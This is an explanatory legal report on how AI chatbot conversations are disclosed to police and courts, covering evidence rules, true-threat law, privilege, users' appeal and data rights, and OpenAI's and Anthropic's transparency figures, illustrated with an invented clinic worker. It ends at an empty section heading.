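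Wang declined to reconsider on 2 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Eight days later, OpenAI (2025) also filed an objection to an order to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. Stein upheld the disclosure in January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but he found that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

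The experiments on interviews and chat logs showed that removing names does not make every chat anonymous. If only one conversation in 10,000 still revealed its author, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations. OpenAI says that only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the logs, so the immediate risk is disclosure to a limited group.

Chats filed in court can become public. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Corley ruled that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to keep the attacker's logs secret, and set their release for 8 December 2026. According to The Canadian Press, she also rejected OpenAI's arguments based on the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

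### Demands from other countries

Foreign police can sometimes send a demand directly to OpenAI's American company. OpenAI's policy allows it to comply if the demand would bind a company in the requesting country and is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise, the police must use a government-to-government route, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which American authorities obtain the data for them. Agreements with the United States let British and Australian authorities send some orders directly to American providers.

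For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, authorities outside Ireland normally have to go through Irish legal channels. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has also let authorities in participating member states order certain service providers in another member state to hand over data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot with a saved history might qualify, though less clearly than cloud storage does.

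In Canada, police can require a company to preserve data without a judge's approval, but they generally need a production order to obtain it. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) explains that a judge can issue one if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it. Canadian law protects IP addresses and the names linked to them better than American law, under which police can usually get both with a subpoena. Canada's Supreme Court has held that police generally need judicial authorisation to link an IP address to a subscriber's name, and in 2024 it held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the IP address itself.

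## What do chat logs prove in court?

A chat log can show what someone typed into an account and when. To use it against a defendant, a prosecutor has to show that the log is genuine, that the defendant typed the words, and that typing them was a crime or helps to prove one. Courts have long dealt with the first two problems in cases about emails and Facebook messages. The third is harder, because the law on threats developed around words that people send to each other. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*, The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, so there are few rulings to rely on.

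### Is the log genuine?

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, the side offering a document must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. The threshold is low because the judge decides only whether a jury could accept the document as genuine, and the other side can still argue that it isn't.

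A screenshot is easy to fake, so it usually needs a witness who can explain where it came from. Records from the AI company are easier to authenticate. Rule 902 lets an employee certify in writing that the company kept the records in the ordinary course of business, or that a reliable computer process produced them, so nobody from the company has to testify. The same rule covers data that police copy from a seized phone. An examiner can show that the copy matches the original by comparing their hashes.

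A genuine log can still mislead if it is incomplete. ChatGPT lets users edit an earlier prompt and get a new answer, so one saved chat may have several branches, and a printout may not show which one the user finally relied on. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. In an American court, the Brazilian farmer's lawyer could use this rule to ask for ChatGPT's missing replies.

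### Who typed it?

A company can vouch for its records but not for who wrote the messages in them. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from Facebook. A federal appeals court held that Facebook could confirm only that the accounts had exchanged messages at particular times. The prosecutors still won, because some of the recipients had met the defendant in person and he had admitted that the account was his. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), another appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the defendant created a social-media profile bearing his name and photograph.

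In *Browne*, recipients of the messages could testify about who sent them. A chatbot conversation has no human recipient, so prosecutors have to rely on other evidence to link the user to the chat.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment card on the account | The defendant owns the account | Who was typing |
| IP address and login times | Someone used the account from the defendant's home or workplace | Who in the building it was |
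| The chat on the defendant's own phone | Someone used a device the defendant normally carries | Whether somebody borrowed it, or an AI agent wrote the prompt |
| Personal facts in the chat | The writer knew the defendant's life well | Whether a relative or an impersonator wrote it |
| Matching texts or actions outside the chat | The writer and the defendant had the same plans or grievances | Coincidence, if the match is vague |

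These links are most convincing when they come from unrelated sources. Heron's card and email address would both be consistent with her colleague having typed the chat on the clinic's computer, but a text from her own phone repeating the same threat ten minutes later would be much harder to explain if the colleague had typed it.

At trial, the prosecution must prove authorship beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than authentication requires, but it does not have to disprove every imaginable alternative. In *T.R.W. v. State* (2023), a school-threat case before a Florida District Court of Appeal, a juvenile had testified that an unknown person might have sent the messages, and the trial judge called this "unbelievable". Heron would have a stronger defense with specific evidence, such as a surgery record showing that she was in the operating room at the time.

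### The user's words and the model's

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Judges normally exclude it, but Rule 801 lets a party use an opponent's own statements. Prosecutors can therefore quote Heron's prompts against her. If she tried to quote a prompt saying she had never touched the sedatives, they could object that it was hearsay.

Courts generally do not treat a chatbot's answers as hearsay, because the rules of evidence define hearsay as a person's statement. The answers may still be wrong. If a chatbot told Heron that she had "clearly been planning this for weeks", that would be no evidence that she had. The same applies to the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature saves about a user, because the model writes them.

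A chatbot's answers help show what the user had read before typing the next message. At the Palisades fire trial in Los Angeles, jurors heard that the defendant had asked ChatGPT for images of a burning city and cursed at it when it replied that the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). The refusals were useful mainly as context for his reaction.

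A user can also adopt the model's words. If a chatbot asked, "Do you want him to suffer?" and the user typed "yes", prosecutors could treat the question and answer together as the user's statement. Typing "continue" after a long, violent story is much weaker evidence that the user shared the feelings in it.

Prosecutors might also want to use a classifier's score as evidence that a user is dangerous. A rule that a federal advisory committee proposed in 2025 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. An AI company's classifier would probably have trouble meeting that standard without published error rates.

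### When are violent words a crime?

The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are serious statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he knew the messages could seem threatening. The US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone or planned to act.

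The recklessness test for threats presupposes an audience. Justice Elena Kagan described a reckless speaker as one who knows that others could find the statements threatening and "delivers them anyway". A person who tells a chatbot that she will shoot someone probably knows how violent the words sound, but a chatbot may not count as an audience.

Two older school cases show how much it can matter whether a student shared a violent drawing or letter. In *Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004), a teenager had drawn an attack on his school and kept the drawing at home, until his brother unknowingly took it to school two years later. A federal appeals court held that the drawing was not a true threat because the teenager had not knowingly communicated it to anyone. In *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002), another appeals court held that a boy's violent letter about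 a former girlfriend was a true threat. He had not sent her the letter, but the court found that letting a friend read it was enough to count as communicating it.

A user who believes that only software will read a prompt looks more like the teenager with the drawing, because a chatbot is not a person. A user who knows that staff review flagged chats is closer to the boy who showed his letter to a friend. The companies' terms say that staff may read chats, but accepting those terms is weak proof that a user was thinking of this while typing a prompt at five in the morning.

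### Florida Statute 836.10

The Lee County woman is charged under a Florida law that makes these questions unusually pressing. *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (Florida Senate, 2024) makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a written threat to kill or harm another person, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person".

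The law was once much narrower. In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal held that a student's public tweets about his school did not violate the 1913 statute because he had not sent them to the people he threatened. Courthouse News Service reported that the judges suggested the legislature might want to revisit the law. Lawmakers have since dropped the requirement that the threat reach its target.

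A prosecutor can make a strong argument that the statute's current wording covers threats typed to a chatbot. The statute defines an electronic record as any record created, modified or archived electronically, which includes a saved chat. Pressing "send" transmits the words to the AI company's servers, where its reviewers may view them. The law requires only that another person "may" view the threat, and in the Lee County case Anthropic's reviewers did view it.

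The defence can reply that this reading would also make a furious diary entry in an online document a felony, because engineers at the cloud company may be able to open the file. The legislature was also trying to solve a different problem. Its staff analysis of the 2021 amendment contrasts early email, which people sent directly to one another like letters, with social media (Florida Legislature, 2021). "Post" and "send" normally describe putting words in front of other people, and a court can read "transmit" the same way. Courts also generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

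Florida's courts have upheld the law against First Amendment challenges, but those cases involved words or images that defendants had sent to other people. In *Illiana Grigoriou v. State of Florida* (Gerber, 2025), the court rejected a challenge by Grigoriou, who had texted her alleged victim. It relied on an earlier ruling that the statute is valid because it punishes only "threats". A chatbot user can use this reasoning to argue that words she never meant anyone to read are not a threat. In February 2026, Grigoriou asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

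The prosecution has the stronger argument on the wording of the law alone, but the First Amendment argument favours the defence unless prosecutors can show that the user knew people might read her chats. No published ruling appears to have settled the question. The Palm Beach County case did not settle it, because the defendant pleaded guilty and had also sent messages to his former girlfriend.

### Planning and state of mind

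A chat log can be useful evidence even if it contains no threat and writing it was not a crime. In another Florida case, *B.W.B. v. State*, a boy posted a picture of himself on Snapchat in a skull mask with what looked like a gun and the words "Don't go to school tomorrow", according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Florida Case Law Update 24-01* (2023). Prosecutors did not charge him over a notebook he also had, but they argued that it showed he meant the picture as a threat, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal (2023). Prosecutors could use a chat log in the same way.

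Planning a crime in a chat is usually not enough by itself for a conviction. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, so a user cannot conspire with a chatbot. Attempt generally requires a substantial step towards the crime, such as buying a weapon and driving to the target's home. The chat then helps to show why the user took that step.

The timing of a chat can change its meaning. ABC17 News describes a Florida man charged with two murders who allegedly asked ChatGPT what would happen to a person put in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. The question would suggest planning if he asked it before the killings, or an attempt to hide a body if he asked it afterwards. If he asked after reading about the case in the news, it might suggest neither.

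Lawyers also use chats in civil cases. When a teenager sued Meta and other companies over social-media addiction, the companies' lawyers obtained a chat in which he asked what his father meant by saying he would get a million-dollar settlement. The chat could suggest that he had a financial motive, or only that he was confused. His lawyer told The Washington Post that the chats did not affect the outcome.

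The Palisades fire case is the best-known test of chats as evidence of motive. Prosecutors accused a former Uber driver of starting a small fire on 1 January 2025 that smouldered underground and a week later became a fire that killed 12 people. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* reports that they used more than 8,000 of his ChatGPT interactions to argue that he wanted revenge on society. He had asked the chatbot why he was always so angry, and railed against the rich. He had also asked whether he would be responsible if a cigarette he dropped started a fire, which could be an innocent worry or an attempt to prepare an excuse.

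Almost anyone who sent a chatbot 8,000 messages would type something that would sound bad in court. To show what the logs lacked, the defence got a federal agent to agree under cross-examination that investigators had found no searches about arson or how to start a fire, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. The judge, Anne Hwang, had barred prosecutors from telling jurors that the defendant had burned a Bible, which his ChatGPT prompts mentioned, because this would prejudice them against him. But she warned the defence not to claim that he had no history of burning things.

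In June 2026 the first jury in Jonathan Rinderknecht's Palisades Fire case split 10 to 2 for acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said the logs proved nothing and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*). A second jury convicted him on 20 November. Prosecutors had phone data placing him near the fire as it grew, and said he had lied to investigators about where he was (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). The jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*), so the conviction does little to show that chats about anger or inequality persuade juries.

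### When the company searched first

Judges can exclude evidence that police obtain through an unconstitutional search. Judge Hwang refused to exclude the Palisades Fire defendant's ChatGPT images, which investigators had found on his phone under a warrant (Law360, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). Referrals raise a different question because the company reads the chats before police have a warrant.

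Under the private search doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not apply when a private party searches on its own initiative, and police may repeat that search without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already seen, but needed a separate justification to go further.

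According to Constantin, Anthropic's reviewers read the Lee County woman's messages before reporting them, so deputies could probably read those messages without a warrant. If the reviewers had read only ten messages but sent police her entire history, police access to the rest would be open to challenge. Courts disagree about files that only software has examined. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. A year earlier, another appeals court had allowed police to view files after a similar match. Both cases involved hash matching, which is extremely accurate. When a classifier flags a new text as threatening, police have much less reason to claim that they already know what it contains.

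The private search doctrine does not apply if the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railways as government agents when they tested workers for drugs, even where federal rules only permitted the tests, because the government had strongly encouraged the testing and wanted the results. Courts have generally held that the duty to report child sexual abuse material does not make a provider an agent, since the law does not require the provider to look for it. A law requiring AI companies to report threats they happen to find would probably be upheld for the same reason. Requiring them to scan every chat for threats would be much riskier, because a court could view the scanning as a warrantless government search of millions of people.

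Regular contact with police does not by itself turn a company's search into a government search. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Yahoo had acted for its own reasons when it investigated child exploitation on its service, even though it had worked with law enforcement. The result could be different if the FBI gave OpenAI a name and asked its staff to read that person's chats.

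Who searched first matters only if the Fourth Amendment protects chats at all, which *Chatrie* left open.

### Are the chats privileged?

Some people use chatbots to prepare for a court case and then try to keep those chats from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for litigation, such as notes on strategy.

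In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff considered about 31 documents recording an executive's conversations with Claude. The executive had used Claude to outline his defence after learning he was the target of a fraud investigation, and FBI agents seized the documents from his home. Rakoff held that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to third parties, including regulators. The executive had also typed in information from his lawyers, and Rakoff found that sharing it with Claude waived any privilege it had.

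Rakoff also rejected work-product protection because the executive had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if a lawyer had told the executive to use Claude, since it could then resemble an expert working for the lawyer.

Courts in civil cases have been more willing to protect chat logs. In June 2026, Texas judge Grant Dorfman ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could be protected as work product, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. He followed federal decisions in Michigan and Colorado, which held that people lose this protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Sharing material with an AI tool did neither. But Dorfman ordered the company to reveal which of the other side's documents it had given to ChatGPT.

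The conflict between these rulings is narrower than the one Foley & Lardner describe, a split over whether sharing material with an AI tool forfeits work-product protection. In *Heppner*, Rakoff relied on disclosure to Anthropic when he rejected attorney-client privilege, but he denied work-product protection because no lawyer had been involved. Federal civil rules expressly protect material that a party prepares for litigation without a lawyer. According to The Law Reporters, the New York judge who blocked a lender's subpoena for a self-represented man's chats distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case.

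## What can a user do when a company has accused them?

Suppose the colleague who used Heron's account on the clinic's computer also typed that he would poison their manager. OpenAI bans Heron, reports her to the police and later describes the case in a threat report. She can appeal the ban, but OpenAI may never tell her about the police referral, and she has no clear procedure for disputing the threat report. She would have stronger rights if she lived in the European Union.

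### Why companies do not owe users due process

The US Constitution bars governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process. Due process usually means telling people the case against them and letting them answer it before a neutral decision-maker. Constitutional limits like this rarely bind private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private nonprofit that had suspended two producers from public-access television, even though New York City had chosen the nonprofit to run the channels.

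A company can become subject to these limits if the government forces its decision or takes part in it, but this is hard to prove. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), Twitter had penalised a user after a California state office flagged one of his posts to the company. A federal appeals court held that Twitter had still acted privately because it had applied its own rules. OpenAI's ban would probably count as private even if a detective had alerted the company to Heron.

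The Constitution does bind the police, but it gives Heron little chance to answer an accusation before they arrest or charge her. Officers can question her employer without telling her why. She can refuse to answer their questions and hire a lawyer, but she has no general right to see what OpenAI sent them. They need probable cause to arrest her. A judge must normally review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours, but may hear only the police's side. Heron would usually see the evidence only after prosecutors charged her.

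The Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that damage to a person's reputation alone does not entitle them to due process, either. Police in Kentucky had given shopkeepers a flyer that showed a man among "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him.

### Appealing against a ban

On one page, OpenAI tells banned users to look for the reason in the email it sent them and to appeal through the link there. But in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a page on how it enforces its rules, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. OpenAI doesn't promise on either page to show users the chat or the reviewer's notes that led to the ban.

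Without that evidence, Heron may struggle to show that somebody else was typing. OpenAI asks users who appeal to give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access. Heron could send proof that she was busy elsewhere at the time, but only if she knew which chat had caused the ban. OpenAI might keep the account closed even if it believed her. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, make users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

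Anthropic's procedure is similar. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users must log in to reach the appeal form. They can also export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A user could therefore lose access to the full conversation she needs to show what a message meant. Neither company's appeal page sets a deadline for a decision or offers a review by someone outside the company.

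Appeals sometimes succeed. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company overturned about one ban for every ten appeals in the first half of 2026. On OpenAI's forum, some users say their appeals gave them little chance to explain themselves, though nobody has verified their claims. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan writes that OpenAI never named the policy he had broken, rejected his appeal within a day and refused further appeals. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, another user, seeyoshirun, reports a rejection after 16 minutes, with no chance to explain an adult creative-writing project. A person reviewed the case only after the user complained on the forum.

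If an appeal fails, an American user can take the dispute further. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* describes a 60-day period for settling complaints. After that, either side can start arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case. Users can opt out of mandatory arbitration.

A user cannot undo a court order by appealing to the company. In the California stalking lawsuit, a judge ordered that the man's account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman suing OpenAI had asked for the block.

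### Finding out about a referral

When OpenAI describes its referrals to the police, it does not mention telling the user before or afterwards. A ban might make Heron suspect a referral, but most bans do not lead to one. No appeal could undo a referral, since the police would already have her chats. At most, she could ask OpenAI to send the police a correction.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users when a government demands their data. A referral is not a response to a demand, so these promises probably do not cover it. The promises would apply if the police followed up with a warrant for the rest of Heron's chats, but both companies make exceptions.

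OpenAI may withhold notice if notifying the user could endanger someone or be counterproductive, for example because someone has compromised the account. If a thief had taken over Heron's account, a notice sent there might warn the thief, but withholding it would also leave Heron uninformed. In its *Government Requests Report*, Anthropic makes an exception for "extraordinary situations", such as an imminent risk of serious harm. Both companies also withhold notice when the law requires it. OpenAI promises to notify the user once a legal ban expires, but Anthropic's report does not mention notifying users later.

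Such a ban is usually a gag order. Under the SCA, a judge can forbid a provider to tell anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, result in lost evidence or intimidated witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The statute sets no maximum length for the order. It also does not require police to notify a user whose chats they obtain with a warrant, so a gag order can leave the user unaware until an arrest.

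These gag orders cover legal process, which a referral doesn't involve. So a company that never tells a cleared user about a referral is usually following its own policy rather than a court order.

### Disputing a threat report

The companies' appeal pages let users contest warnings, suspensions and closures, but not statements in threat reports. If OpenAI described a poisoning plot by a worker at a veterinary clinic and named the town, Heron's neighbours could probably identify her. In the United States, OpenAI would have no general duty to warn her before publication, show her its evidence or print her reply.

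The accused user could write to the company or publish a denial, but a public denial would confirm to everyone that the report was about her. An accused company such as Moonshot has less anonymity to lose and can publish its own records.

### Stronger rights in the European Union

If Heron lived in Dublin, the GDPR would let her request a copy of the personal data OpenAI holds about her. The company would normally have a month to answer. The copy should probably include reviewers' notes, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam are the candidate's personal data. She could also ask OpenAI to correct an inaccurate record.

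A user might discover a referral through the right of access. In January 2023, the Court held that a company must normally name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks. But the GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry, and national laws can limit access to protect criminal investigations. OpenAI could argue that either rule allows it to leave out the police. The first argument is weaker for a referral, because there may have been no inquiry when OpenAI sent the data.

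The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this rule to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, because it found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A chatbot ban might be significant enough for a freelance programmer who depends on the account, but probably not for most users. Referrals fall outside the rule if a human reviewer makes a real decision about each one.

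The DSA gives users further rights, but which ones they have depends on the type of service.

| Right | Services it covers | Does it apply to a ban over private chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Probably, if storing chats makes the chatbot a hosting service |
| Free internal complaint (Article 20) | Online platforms | Doubtful, because nobody else sees private chats |
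| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Complaint to a national regulator (Article 53) | All intermediary services | Yes, if the DSA covers the chat function |

The statement of reasons would help Heron most. OpenAI would have to explain the facts behind the ban, the rule she had allegedly broken, whether software played a part and how she could challenge the decision. It would not have to tell her about a referral.

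*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users configure and can share. It also argues that custom GPTs give ChatGPT some features of an online platform. If OpenAI removed a user's public GPT, that user would therefore have a stronger claim than Heron to the complaint and dispute procedures.

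In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. It does not give Heron a right to an internal complaint, because that right covers only online platforms. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

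The companies' own statements leave users unsure whether the DSA covers their case. OpenAI tells European users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the DSA covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, so it might consider the DSA irrelevant to a user's complaint about a ban over private chats.

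Where outside dispute settlement is available, the decisions do not bind either side. Platforms must engage in good faith, and users can still go to court at any stage, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Dawn reports that one dispute body, Appeals Centre Europe, accused social media platforms of often refusing to engage with it.

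Heron could also rely on her contract. OpenAI's European terms require it to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, and they let consumers sue in their local courts. But if she used ChatGPT for work, such as drawing up the clinic's staff rota, OpenAI could invoke its business terms. These send disputes to courts in San Francisco and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount she paid over the previous year, whichever is greater.

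### Suing over a false accusation

In the United States, Heron could sue OpenAI for defamation if it made a false factual statement about her to someone else and was at fault. Winning would be difficult if OpenAI worded its statement carefully. Because her colleague typed the threat, it would be false to say "the account holder threatened to kill her manager", but "this account sent a threat" would still be true.

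Many states give people extra protection from lawsuits when they report a suspected crime. In *Fridovich v. Fridovich* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that someone who makes a false report to the police before charges are filed is liable for defamation only if they acted mainly to harm the person they accused. Courts are often just as reluctant to allow negligence claims, which allege carelessness, because people who fear being sued over an honest mistake might not call the police.

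A threat report doesn't have the special protection that police reports have, so a false accusation in one may be easier to challenge. The report can be defamatory without naming Heron if readers could reasonably tell whom it is about. Words such as "likely" do not always protect the company. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts.

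A user that competes with the company may also be able to sue it for false advertising. In 2023, a federal appeals court let the software company Enigma pursue such a claim against its rival Malwarebytes, which had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and "threats". Moonshot might try a similar claim against Anthropic, but it would then probably have to disclose its own server records.

If the SCA covers ChatGPT, Heron could also sue OpenAI for disclosing her chats unlawfully. A user who wins is entitled to at least $1,000. But the emergency exception requires only a good-faith belief that someone is in danger. Even if no exception applied, OpenAI would have a complete defence if it believed in good faith that the statute allowed the disclosure. Heron would probably need evidence that OpenAI's reviewers had ignored obvious signs of a mistake, and that evidence would be in OpenAI's files.

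A Verizon customer's lawsuit overcame such defences for a time. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how Synchronoss, which ran Verizon's cloud storage, matched two of his images to a list of hashes. The clearinghouse NCMEC had tagged one as "apparent" child sexual abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed". Synchronoss reported both, and police arrested him because of the second report. He later got the charges dropped. He maintains that both images clearly showed adults.

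In *Lawshe v. Verizon* (2025), a federal judge in Florida dismissed the customer's claims over the image labeled "apparent" because the companies had a duty to report it and the law shielded them from liability. The judge let his defamation and Stored Communications Act claims over the other image proceed. Its "unconfirmed" label did not give the companies enough knowledge to trigger the duty to report. Synchronoss had also stated that it had viewed the whole image, but the customer alleged that nobody had looked at it. If that statement was false, it could amount to malice, which would remove the companies' immunity.

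The parties settled in January 2026, and the judge vacated the ruling the next month at their request, so it sets no precedent. Its reasoning could still interest AI companies' users, especially if a company told police that a person had reviewed chats that only software had scanned. The immunity at issue covers reports of child abuse, so a company that reported a violent threat would need other defences.

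Pfefferkorn welcomed the end of the ruling. She argues that providers file too many reports for courts to examine each one, and that the fear of lawsuits could lead providers to stop looking for abuse. She also acknowledges that the law encourages providers to report too much, since they risk large fines for failing to report and usually pay nothing for a mistaken report. Amazon, for example, admitted that its reports from checking AI training data included "a high percentage of false positives".

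### Possible safeguards and the case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from users they accuse. If the colleague had been the account holder, telling him about the referral could have led him to destroy evidence or attack sooner. A detailed account of what triggered the flag could teach others to avoid detection. Threat reports may also rely on information that partners shared in confidence.

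These reasons support a delay, but they are much weaker once police have cleared the user. Federal law forbids US banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspicious transactions. AI companies face no such general ban, so OpenAI could, for example, notify users 90 days after a referral unless police gave a specific reason to wait longer. It would need to learn from the police how the case ended, and it might still withhold notice if the user seemed likely to retaliate against someone.

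A second reviewer could prevent some false referrals. In the invented example of a billion users, the company refers 89 attackers and 1,000 innocent people. If a second reviewer cleared 90% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the attackers, the company would refer 80 attackers and 100 innocent people, and the share of correct referrals would rise from 8% to 44%. The company would also miss nine attackers it would otherwise have referred. The improvement would be smaller if both reviewers made the same mistakes, so the second should judge the full conversation, including the model's replies, before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

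Before publishing a threat report, a company could ask the accused for a reply when this would not endanger anyone. If the attribution proved wrong, the company could correct the original page, and it should also tell everyone who had received the accusation privately. Otherwise, OpenAI could correct its report about Heron while another AI company it had warned continued to refuse her an account. The GDPR already requires companies to pass corrections on to recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

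## What do transparency reports show, and what do they leave out?

AI companies rarely tell users about referrals, and gag orders can stop them from telling users about legal demands. Transparency reports are therefore the main public evidence of how often companies disclose user data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for each half-year. The counts show that police ask for chatbot data much more often than they used to, but they leave out companies' voluntary reports of violent threats.

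### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. It received more than four times as many in the second half of 2025, and the number more than doubled again in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's summary page.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
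| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Police mostly ask OpenAI who a user is. In early 2026, 78% of their requests were non-content requests, which are for details such as a name or payment record. Content requests are for the chats themselves, and emergency requests are made without a court order.

Some of the growth may come from OpenAI's own reports to the authorities. Officers who receive a worrying chat from the company may need a warrant for the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI would count that warrant as a content request.

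Companies do not comply with every request. The table shows how many requests led OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose data.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 43 of 57 (75%) | 146 of 224 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Content | 10 of 13 (77%) | 62 of 75 (83%) | 2 of 2 |
| Emergency | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 (10%) | No requests |
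| All | 54 of 71 (76%) | 209 of 309 (68%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. The report on late 2025 was the newest one listed on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that collects such figures, as of its July 2026 update.

### What a disclosure rate can hide

Anthropic's lower disclosure rate does not necessarily mean it resists police more than OpenAI does. It received few requests, and it encourages agencies to ask its business customers for data directly. A customer might then hand over the same chats, and Anthropic would not count that as a disclosure.

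OpenAI reports how many requests led it to disclose data, but not what kind of data or how much. Suppose police served a warrant for two years of chats by Heron, the invented clinic worker, and OpenAI gave them only her email address. OpenAI could still count that warrant as a content request that led to disclosure, so police may have received conversations in fewer than 62 cases.

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* has a more useful breakdown. Of the 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, Microsoft disclosed content in 5% and only non-content data in 61%. It rejected 21% and found no data for the remaining 13%. Microsoft's overall disclosure rate of 66% is close to OpenAI's 68%, but Microsoft's report separates the requests it rejected from those for which it found no data. It also lists reasons for rejecting a request,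 including a missing signature, wrong dates, the wrong company or an overly broad demand.

A similar breakdown would help explain why OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in late 2025. The other nine may have concerned people without accounts, or OpenAI may have doubted that anyone was in danger. If it wrongly rejected a request, someone could have died, but readers cannot tell from the published figures whether OpenAI made that mistake.

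### Requests, accounts and people

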